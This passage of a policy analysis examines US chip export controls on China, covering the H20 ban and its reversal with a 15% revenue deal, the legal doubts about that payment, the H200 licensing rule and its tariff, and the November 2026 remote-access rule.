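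If Dickerson was right, the part of the market open to Applied shrank from about 90% to less than 80%. That would cut its Chinese sales by at least 11% if nothing else changed. China's share of Applied's revenue fell by more than that, from nearly 40% at its peak to about 25%, so weaker demand after the buying rush probably also contributed. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies described a debate about whether Applied was also losing customers to rivals in the business still open to it, though the company insisted it was not.

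A lost American sale does far less for security when US export rules are stricter than other countries' and a foreign competitor can supply the tools instead. Suppose a Chinese plant orders $100 million of etching tools from Lam and BIS refuses the license. If no one else can supply them, Lam loses the sale and the plant can't expand. If Tokyo Electron can legally supply similar tools, Lam loses just as much, but the plant expands anyway and the money goes to a Japanese company.

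Replacing a supplier takes time. The customer has to test the new machine and adjust its manufacturing process, and may end up with fewer working chips. A rule that only the United States enforces can therefore still delay a plant, but the delay shortens as foreign rivals and Chinese toolmakers gain experience with these customers.

American companies still sell a lot in China despite this disadvantage. Applied, Lam and KLA together had $19 billion of revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. Their factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia help explain the difference. US export statistics alone would therefore overstate the controls' cost to the companies. The fall in shipments may still reflect a loss for American workers if companies move production abroad, though wages, tariffs and the location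 of other customers also affect where companies produce.

### Estimates for American suppliers as a whole

Company forecasts cover a few large firms, which choose what to publish. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues, covers American suppliers more broadly. It uses a database of business relationships to identify the American suppliers of Chinese organizations under US export restrictions. It compares those suppliers with companies that had no such customers, before and after the restrictions.

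The affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than the wider market's movement would predict. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total. Affected suppliers also received less bank lending, earned lower profits and employed fewer people than the comparison group. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some not under restrictions. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

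The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not a year of lost sales. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so a permanent loss of $13 billion in annual profit would reduce market value by about $130 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Investors may also have been reacting to the risk of further restrictions or Chinese retaliation, and if they overreacted, the real loss was smaller.

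The results for lending, profits and jobs are firmer evidence of harm because they record what happened to the companies afterwards. They show that the affected suppliers did worse than other companies, but the total loss to the American economy could be smaller if workers, loans and customers moved to those other companies. The study also covers restrictions on named Chinese customers in many industries, so its total isn't the cost of the chip controls. The AI boom has since given toolmakers an unusually good chance to replace Chinese customers, which many suppliers in the study did not have.

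In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, modeled what would happen if American companies lost all their chip sales to China. It estimated that they would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, cut research and development by about $14 billion, or 24%, and employ over 80,000 fewer people.

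ITIF's $77 billion estimate is for a rule that the United States has not adopted. Most chips sold to China are not advanced AI chips, and American companies can still sell them there. The estimate counts lost Chinese sales without subtracting what companies could sell elsewhere. ITIF's research forecast assumes that research spending falls with sales, but Applied and Nvidia both increased their research budgets after losing Chinese business. They did so during a boom, however, and lost far less than ITIF assumes. The figures are most useful as a warning about a complete break with China, especially for companies that make ordinary chips and have few other places to sell them.

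The two estimates therefore can't confirm or refute each other. Crosignani and colleagues show that restrictions measurably harmed the companies they affected, even though the largest toolmakers earned record profits. ITIF estimates how much larger the harm could become if officials tightened the restrictions much further.

### Whose losses count in Washington

ASML's lost sales are weak evidence of American resolve, because US officials have little reason to give them the same weight as losses at home. In the formula B > w × C, the weight w is probably much lower for a company in the Netherlands than for one in California. Some of ASML's shareholders and employees are American, but the Dutch government bears most of the lost tax revenue and hears most of the complaints. The Dutch decision to restrict ASML is better evidence of how much the Dutch will give up for security, or for good relations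 with Washington.

Allied controls can even help American companies. If Japan stops Tokyo Electron from selling an etching tool that Lam can't sell either, Lam no longer loses that customer to Tokyo Electron. Controls on lithography machines don't help American toolmakers in this way, because they sell almost none. A Chinese plant that can't buy a scanner from ASML also has less use for the deposition and etching tools that Applied and Lam would have sold it. When Washington presses the Dutch to restrict ASML further, it therefore puts some American sales at risk, which tests its willingness to keep tightening the controls.

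The order in which governments acted is better evidence. BIS restricted American toolmakers months before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. US officials accepted that American companies would bear the cost alone for a time, with no guarantee that the allies would follow. Officials had less reason to expect heavy losses when they tightened the tool rules in October 2023 and December 2024, because Chinese orders were booming.

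The December 2024 tool rules exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries, which suggests a limit to how much officials would strain relations with allies. The MATCH Act would reverse the decision to exempt them if allied governments refused to adopt similar controls.

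## The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to have a license to sell the H20 in China. In July it said sales could resume, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Since the chip did not change during those four months, the reversal must reflect a change in what officials believed about it, in the pressures on them, or in what they could get in return for allowing sales.

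### From the ban to the first licenses

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | Huang visits the White House. |
| April 9 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the H20 in China. |
| April 14 | The government says the requirement will last indefinitely. |
| April 30 | Huang speaks at a White House event on investment. |
| July 14 | Nvidia says it will resume H20 sales, days after Huang met Trump again. |
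| Early August | Huang meets Trump. Two days later the Commerce Department starts issuing licenses, and the 15% terms become public. |
| Late August | Nvidia reports that it has shipped no H20s under the licenses. |

By the time Huang met Trump in January, the administration had considered tighter limits on Nvidia's sales, and the success of DeepSeek's models was increasing Chinese demand for the H20. After the meeting, Trump would not say whether he planned to ban more chips, according to Fortune (2025).

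BIS imposed the ban by sending Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular product without changing the published rules. The stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025). The requirement covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The H20 was strong on both measures, which the 2023 thresholds had not limited.

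Officials can send such a letter without public comment or a published cost estimate, so outsiders can't tell what losses they expected. They can also reverse course just as quietly by granting licenses.

Nvidia and AMD announced in July that the government would let them resume sales of the H20 and the MI308. Their agreement to pay the government 15% of their revenue from China chip sales became public only in August, when an unnamed US official confirmed the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*. Trump said he first asked for 20% and Huang bargained him down.

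Fortune (2025) dated the first licenses to July, but Nvidia's filing, quoted by Capital Brief, dated them to August. The filing is the better evidence, and it puts the first license about three weeks after the July announcement.

### Why a slow chip mattered

With slow processing but fast memory, the H20 was weak at training large models and strong at running them.

Running models was becoming a larger part of what AI chips were used for. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so the chip has to read their parameters from memory many more times. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, as in the earlier example, generating 10,000 words or pieces of words for one user would take an H20 at least 175 seconds and an H100 at least 209. Developers train these models partly by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the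 successful attempts, so a chip that generates text quickly can help with some of the training too.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that Chinese companies were already using H20s for training. It wrote that Tencent was running H20s at a site where a large model was trained, and that this very probably broke the rule on chips for supercomputers, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. It takes almost seven H20s to match the raw processing speed of one H100. A company that can buy tens of thousands of H20s can still build a large training cluster, though it will need more space, power and networking than it would with H100s.

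If the Institute was right about Tencent, the older supercomputer rule was not working. That rule applied only when the seller knew where a chip was going, while a license requirement lets officials examine the buyer before each sale. Believing that buyers were combining large numbers of H20s was therefore enough reason to support the April ban, even for someone whose opinion of the chip had not risen since 2023.

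Trump took the opposite view in August, calling the H20 "obsolete" and an "old chip", as Fortune (2025) reported. It was obsolete compared with Nvidia's newest products, but its value to China depended on what else Chinese companies could buy, and they had bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began. Bessent addressed the alternatives more directly when he argued that Huawei had an equivalent chip. He did not establish whether Huawei could make enough of them to replace the 1.5 million H20s that Bernstein expected China to buy in a year.

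The military value of the H20 is harder to establish. Tencent and DeepSeek are commercial developers, so the danger is mainly that the Chinese armed forces could use their models or rent computing power. BIS had argued since 2023 that frontier models could improve weapons design and military planning. Officials who accept that argument have reason to worry about any chip that helps run such models. But if the armed forces need only a little computing power, they would probably get it whether or not Nvidia sells the H20, and the ban would limit China's AI industry with little direct military effect.

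### The official reasons and the dates

The H20's age may explain why officials felt comfortable allowing it, but not why they changed their minds within 14 weeks. The chip was just as slow in April as in July. Nvidia says it began shipping Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded version of its Blackwell generation, in the quarter to July, which slightly widened the gap between the H20 and the best American chips. But that gap was already very large when officials imposed the ban, and their stated concern was what the H20 could do in a supercomputer, regardless of how it compared with Nvidia's other chips.

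**Keeping China on American technology.** The dates fit this reason better. Huang argued publicly in May that the ban would push Chinese developers toward Huawei, and Sacks and Lutnick were making much the same case by mid-July. Officials could have been persuaded once they saw the ban in operation. But industry had been warning about Chinese substitutes since 2022, so the government already knew the argument in April. Officials also did not act as if they were in a hurry to win back customers, since they let three weeks pass before the first license and then asked for a payment that made the chips harder to sell.

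**The trade talks.** China restricted exports of rare earth magnets on April 4, five days before the letter about the H20. American manufacturers soon ran short. The two governments negotiated in Geneva in May and London in June, and the H20 returned about a month after the London talks. Of the three reasons, the trade talks are the clearest change between April and July. But they don't explain why officials restricted the chip when the magnet controls were already in place. Officials may have underestimated how much those controls would hurt. They may also have wanted something to give up in the negotiations, in which case the ban is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the chip was.

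Huang's meetings with Trump are mixed evidence that he influenced the decisions. His January visit did not prevent the ban, and nearly eleven weeks passed between his April appearance at the White House and the announcement that sales could resume. That announcement came within days of his July meeting, and the licenses came within two days of his August meeting. This timing may reflect his influence, or it may reflect that executives ask for meetings when a decision is near. The August meeting is stronger evidence of influence than the July one because the two men bargained over the payment.

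### What a 15% payment can show

The payment did not change who received the chips, and would have reduced the security risk only if it raised prices enough for Chinese companies to buy fewer. To collect as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have had to raise its prices by almost 18%. It told investors it might not be able to pass on any of the charge, in which case Chinese buyers would get the same number of chips at the same price.

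The fee is a flat share of revenue, so it is not tied to the risk of a sale. Officials who wanted to charge for risk could have based it on a chip's processing speed or memory bandwidth, or charged more for buyers with military connections. If Nvidia halved the price of an H20, the payment would also halve, though the chip would be just as useful to its buyer. The bargaining over whether the fee would be 20% or 15% also had nothing to do with risk. The difference is about $770 on a chip priced at about $15,300, the average implied by Bernstein's forecast.

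All of this supports the view that access was for sale. Trump said that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something." A former export control official called such agreements "bribery or blackmail, or both", according to Reason (2025). But in bribery a company buys a favor from the government, whereas in blackmail the government takes money from a company that can't easily refuse. If Huang's access had been as valuable as critics suggest, one might have expected Nvidia to get its licenses for free.

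The payment is also what one would expect if officials thought the risk was small, because they would then see any money from the sales as a gain. Bessent defended the arrangement by saying that no security concern required controls on these particular chips, according to Fortune (2025). He called it a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries, which makes it sound like a way of raising money rather than a policy on dangerous chips.

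But if the H20 posed no security problem, as Bessent argued, the simplest response would have been to withdraw the license requirement. Nvidia would then have had no reason to pay. The government could ask for money only because it kept a control that its own Treasury Secretary considered unnecessary. Officials might have wanted to keep examining buyers even for a low-risk chip, but they could have done that without the charge.

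The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, called mixing revenue with security decisions "a bad mistake." Officials could approve a harmful sale because it brings in money. They would also have a reason to restrict harmless products, since companies pay nothing for permission they already have. Both incentives would make later licensing decisions weaker evidence of what officials think about security.

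### The legal problem

The Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a US state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this clause to a charge Congress had placed on cargo leaving American ports. The government had called the charge a user fee, but the Court found that it was a tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*.

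A user fee is lawful because it pays for something the government provides, such as space at a public dock. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that courts ask whether the charge roughly matches the exporter's use of the service, and are more skeptical if it depends on the value of the goods. A 15% share of revenue fails that test because reviewing a license for $1 billion of chips doesn't cost BIS a thousand times as much as reviewing one for $1 million. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could describe the payment as a user fee.

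The government's best answer is that the H20 can reach China without entering the United States, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that the Export Clause may therefore not apply, since it refers to goods exported "from any State". The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

That answer does not address the second obstacle, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application. Nvidia must apply to BIS for a license because American controls still apply to its chips outside the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore found no statutory basis for the payment, wherever the chips ship from. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing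 process, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The government's natural defense would be that it granted the licenses on their merits and the companies separately agreed to contribute. That would be difficult to argue because Trump himself described the payment as his condition for allowing the sales. But no court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, so how broadly judges would read "in connection with" is uncertain.

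Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues as a third objection that only Congress can impose taxes, and that a charge is a tax, whatever the president calls it, if it raises general revenue without covering the cost of a service. Dong, who works for a group that litigates over technology safety, thinks a court could hear the case. The 2018 law shields many BIS decisions from ordinary review, but she argues that judges can still act when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition.

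The harder problem is finding someone to sue. A plaintiff has to show that the arrangement caused an injury that a court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would meet that test if they paid, but winning could leave them without licenses. Dong suggests several others:

- cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who might buy H20s instead
- American customers waiting for chips made with the same scarce factory capacity
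- states that would collect less corporate income tax if the payment reduced Nvidia's profits

She thinks Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have perhaps the most straightforward claim, because the licenses expose them to more competition. But they would be unsympathetic plaintiffs in a case about American security, and American companies may hesitate to challenge a president whose officials decide on their licenses. An arrangement can therefore last a long time even if a court would probably strike it down.

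### No regulation, and no clear record of payment

In the year after the deal, the government issued no regulation requiring the 15% payment. In August 2025, Kress said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no such rule, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, AMD (2026) still described the payment as an expectation and told investors that no regulation existed. For the H200, the administration instead imposed a 25% charge as an import tariff.

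It is less clear whether Nvidia paid anything. By late February 2026 it had sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licenses, so a 15% share would be about $9 million.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company had licenses for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the government's 15 percent share if it shipped them (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another $100 million for the next quarter, according to TrendForce's *AMD 1Q Sales to Slip Despite $100M MI308 China Boost* (2026). It would owe about $74 million on the two quarters combined.

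But AMD's August 2026 account of its export risks mentions no payment. In it, AMD warns that "any request" for a share of the revenue could lead to litigation and raise its costs. That wording would be odd if AMD had already paid, which suggests that it had not, though companies often repeat such warnings from one filing to the next with little revision.

The lack of a regulation helped both the government, which had no published rule for anyone to challenge in court, and the companies, which had no formal debt. It also makes the deal weak evidence of what officials were willing to trade for money, since they may not have collected any.

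### Comparing the government's gain with Nvidia's

The deal looked far more valuable when Trump and Huang made it. Without the ban, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government's share of that would have been $1.1 billion. In late August, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*.

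The table uses the upper figure of $5 billion. Nvidia's gain depends on how much it would have spent to make the chips, so the first two columns are for new chips at different profit margins. The last column is for chips from stock it had already written off, which cost nothing more to make.

| $ million | New chips, 50% margin | New chips, 71.3% margin | Written-off stock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
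| Cost of making the chips | 2,500 | 1,435 | 0 |
| Payment to the government | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Nvidia's gain before tax | 1,750 | 2,815 | 4,250 |

Nvidia would gain about two to six times as much as the government. The highest figure was the most relevant at first because Nvidia had a large stock of H20s that few other customers wanted. It could pay $750 million to sell otherwise nearly worthless inventory for $5 billion, which helps explain why it agreed to a charge that it might have defeated in court.

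The deal was worse for new chips. If customers elsewhere would pay the same price for chips made with the same factory capacity, Nvidia would earn more by selling to them, because it would keep the 15%. The payment also raised the lowest price Nvidia could accept without losing money. A chip that costs $5,000 to make breaks even at $5,000 without the payment, but at about $5,900 with it. That would leave Nvidia less room to respond if Huawei cut its prices.

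The government could gain from H20 sales without imposing the 15% charge or facing a legal dispute, because Nvidia pays income tax on its profits. If all the profit in the first column is taxable at the federal rate of 21%, Nvidia would owe $525 million on $2.5 billion of profit without the charge. With the charge, it would pay $750 million plus about $368 million in tax, assuming the charge is deductible. The government's total would roughly double, from $525 million to $1.12 billion.

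These are small sums for the government. The charge would raise $3 billion over four such quarters, less than a hundredth of 1% of the $37 trillion national debt. Money alone is unlikely to explain why the government gave up a control that officials thought was important. The payment may have had more political value, because it let Trump present the reversal as a deal in which the country got something back.

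### How far the episode separates the four readings

The government appears to have made two decisions, possibly for different reasons. In July it decided to allow the sales, and in August it attached a price. Nobody has shown that officials discussed the payment before the July announcement. If they did not, the payment can't explain why they changed their minds about the chip. It can explain only why the licenses took until August and what the administration thought it could ask of a company waiting for them.

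The reversal rules out an extreme version of the claim that the United States accepts losses for AI leadership. Officials identified a risk in April, said the restriction would last indefinitely, and dropped it in July without publishing any finding that the risk had gone. A more modest version is still consistent with the reversal, because officials kept the ban on the H100 and all faster chips. The April decision also supports this version, since it stopped a trade worth billions of dollars a quarter, though officials may not have known how large the write-downs would be.

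In the earlier formula, officials drop a rule when they think its benefit, B, is smaller than w × C + R, the weighted cost to companies plus the expected harm from retaliation. The payment adds another gain from dropping the rule. If it had been their only reason to do so, Bernstein's forecast would imply that they valued keeping an H20 out of China at less than $2,300. But they may also have wanted magnets or given some weight to Nvidia's profits. With either motive, they could have valued keeping the chip out at considerably more than $2,300 and still allowed its sale.

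The timing favors the trade talks as the explanation for the July reversal, since the magnet shortage clearly worsened after the ban. Huang's influence or a sincere change of strategy could also explain it, because either would have produced a decision at about the same time. Huang's access explains the August charge on chip sales better than the other two explanations do. A strategy of spreading American technology gives no reason to charge for it, and Beijing had no interest in making American chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. However, AMD received identical terms, which Huang's access doesn't easily explain.

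The most useful missing evidence is when someone first proposed the payment. If Trump and Huang discussed it before July 14, the administration may have reopened the Chinese market because Nvidia was willing to pay. If the idea came up afterwards, officials had already decided to allow H20 sales to China and later realized they could charge for them.

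## The H200 licenses and the new restrictions of 2026

Nvidia made the H20 as a weakened chip for China, but it sells the H200 worldwide for training and running large AI models. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and BIS issued a rule allowing this in January 2026. But a second BIS rule, issued in November 2026, made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries.

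### The January rule

According to AsiaOne, Trump's decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, so its timing is consistent with either having influenced him. BIS gave a third reason for considering sales when it published the rule on January 15, calling the change necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence." Officials had previously cited AI leadership as a reason to refuse sales, and BIS did not explain how selling H200s to China would support it.

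The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have based these limits on existing American products rather than on what China could already make. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second according to AMD's published specifications.

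To qualify for case-by-case review, a seller had to meet several conditions:

- The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of what the seller had shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Sales to China could not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment in the United States.
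- The buyer could not be a military user, and had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The cap covers all shipments since a product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could send up to one million to China. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American shipments. This discouraged Nvidia from designing another chip like the H800 or H20 to fit just under the limits. It also reduced the risk of write-downs, since any chip that qualified would have American buyers too.

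The January rule caps each product separately, so a company with two qualifying chips has two allowances. The rule therefore doesn't limit China's total computing power, which the House committee on China had proposed holding to 10% of America's.

A seller could meet the condition on American supply even during a shortage, because the rule takes "normal lead times" into account. A customer who normally waits a year has not suffered a delay after ten months. Without that allowance, the condition would look strict. Huang had said two months earlier that cloud GPUs were sold out, and if American customers were already waiting, almost any sale to China could lengthen their wait.

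Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A single Chinese company could therefore seek about 1.6 billion TPP, twice the 790 million that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries, including India, over three years.

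Few of these chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing's own import limits held back much of the trade, so the low volume is weak evidence of what American officials were prepared to allow.

### How the H200 compares with the H20

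The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications, except TPP, which is calculated from them.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 6.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 times |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 times |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | the same |

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. Running the earlier example of a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H200 would take at least 146 seconds to generate 10,000 words or pieces of words for one user, a modest improvement on the H20's 175 seconds. In training, where processing speed matters most, one H200 can do the work of almost seven H20s.

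Defenders of H20 sales had argued that the chip was too slow to matter much for training, an argument that does not apply to the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it could otherwise get, and so helps it develop better frontier models. Officials had restricted the H20 because it might be used in a supercomputer. Nine months later, they were willing to consider sales of the H200, which is much better suited to building one.

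Officials still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, so Chinese customers would remain a generation behind. This policy is much closer to the old "sliding scale" and Lutnick's aim of selling China the fourth-best chip than to Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible."

### A tariff in place of a revenue share

The government charges 25% on these chips, more than the 15% it had sought on the H20, and collects the money differently, through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the January rule, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, while chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. A seller therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government charges the tariff.

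BIS described the testing as a way to confirm the chips' specifications. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route through the United States as a way to collect the tariff. Sending the chips through the United States for testing can serve both purposes, though the specifications of a chip already on sale there are well known.

The tariff has a much firmer legal basis than the revenue-sharing deal. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. The Constitution bars taxes on exports but allows them on imports. And because customs officials collect the money when the chips enter the United States, the government can argue that it isn't violating the 2018 export control law, which forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an export license.

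A court could still look at the two rules together. BIS will consider a sale under the easier standard only if the chips pass through the United States, and the seller must pay the tariff to bring them there, so the combined effect is a charge on exports to China. The government would also lose its best defense of the H20 deal, that the chips never entered the country, because an H200 that leaves an American port for China is plainly an export from a US state.

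Two other features make the arrangement look more like an export charge than an ordinary tariff. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the charge raises money only if the government withholds that refund. It is also hard to see how importing a chip threatens national security if the owner just tests it and then re-exports it. But courts have generally given presidents wide discretion under Section 232, so a challenge to this arrangement would probably be harder to win than one against the 15% deal.

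If the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 were all H200s, and customs officials valued them at their sale price, the tariff on them would be $600 million. To earn as much per chip as it would without the tariff, Nvidia would have to raise its price by a third, compared with about 18% under the 15% revenue-sharing deal. Like the revenue share, the tariff is therefore a poor tool for keeping Chinese customers on American technology.

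### Chinese companies outside China

The first tightening of 2026 was mostly a clarification. The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a broader one. After BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said in guidance on May 31, 2026, that it did.

BIS added that data center operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". BIS was therefore asking sellers to obey a rule more than two years old, while avoiding disruption to most existing business. The guidance is weak evidence that officials had become willing to accept higher costs.

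The guidance also left a larger gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent it from a foreign data center. Wiley, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy. For example, Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s in Norway through a British cloud company. A ByteDance subsidiary provided 73% of that cloud company's revenue in 2025.

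Officials knew about this gap long before November 2026. BIS asked for public comments on it in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have narrowed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that the House had again passed a bill on remote access despite objections from industry groups and foreign governments.

### The November rule

BIS released its new rule on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later. The rule controls the supply of chips to data centers that rent them out, but doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a foreign data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

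The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would be six times the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold. A company renting up to the limit could therefore do the same training in a little under three times as long.

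The total covers a single data center or several "linked" ones that share work as one system. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H200s from each of four unconnected data centers without triggering the requirement. It would struggle to train one model across all four, but it could use each to run finished models for its customers. The threshold therefore restricts renting large clusters for training more effectively than renting chips to run models.

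Several details determine how much business the rule affects:

- **Changes in use.** If a data center starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a license.
- **Existing customers.** Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.
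- **Recommendation systems.** The license requirement doesn't apply to the systems that choose products or videos for users of online stores and social media. This is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, though the same chips can also train other kinds of AI model.
- **License reviews.** BIS judges applications case by case, so it could still approve much of this business.

The requirement applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. A bill in Congress would address that kind of access.

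The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

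This exemption lowers the cost to American business. Nvidia can keep supplying American cloud companies in the five countries, and those companies may win customers from local rivals waiting for licenses. Foreign data center operators, which have less influence in Washington, bear more of the cost.

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule serves a similar purpose to the old ceilings on chip imports but is much narrower. Most countries face no limit on how many chips they can buy, and buyers in the five named countries face license reviews rather than a national quota.

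### Nvidia's change of leadership

Huang resigned on November 12, four days before BIS released the rule, after reports of his affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The Associated Press, cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026), reported suspicions that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Those suspicions matter to export policy whether or not the executive was spying for China, because the November rule covers businesses like Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Zhang's *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (2026) reports that Chinese experts quoted by the state-run *Global Times* called the spying allegation unsubstantiated and predicted tighter controls.

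On November 17, Nvidia announced that a three-member board committee would oversee export controls. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the company's trade compliance team now reports to the committee. Nvidia also warned customers that the new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Part of that risk comes from earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about their legality "contestable", so operators can't be sure that business they thought was legal will be treated as legal.

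Kress disclosed the halt in H200 shipments on the same day but did not say whether it was permanent. The November rule did not withdraw the January policy, and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, describes the halt as occurring despite American permission. Nvidia may have become more cautious while investigators examined its sales, or it may have run out of customers that Beijing would allow to import the chips.

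Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the six months to October were less than $3.3 billion. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, the average price would be below $5,500, less than half the price analysts expected for the much weaker H20. If the Reuters figure is right, most of the chips were therefore probably not in Nvidia's reported sales. A company with so much undelivered stock would have good reason to stop sending more, even if Washington did not object.

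Trump, meanwhile, was in China to meet Xi. On the day BIS released the rule, he said a push for Huang's return "isn't a bad idea", according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026). On November 22, he publicly called for Nvidia to reinstate Huang.

The next day, eleven days after Huang resigned, the board unanimously reinstated him. Nvidia said it had received input from "senior levels" of the government (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input*). The board was confident that Huang posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but urged Nvidia to continue investigating its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

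### The cost so far

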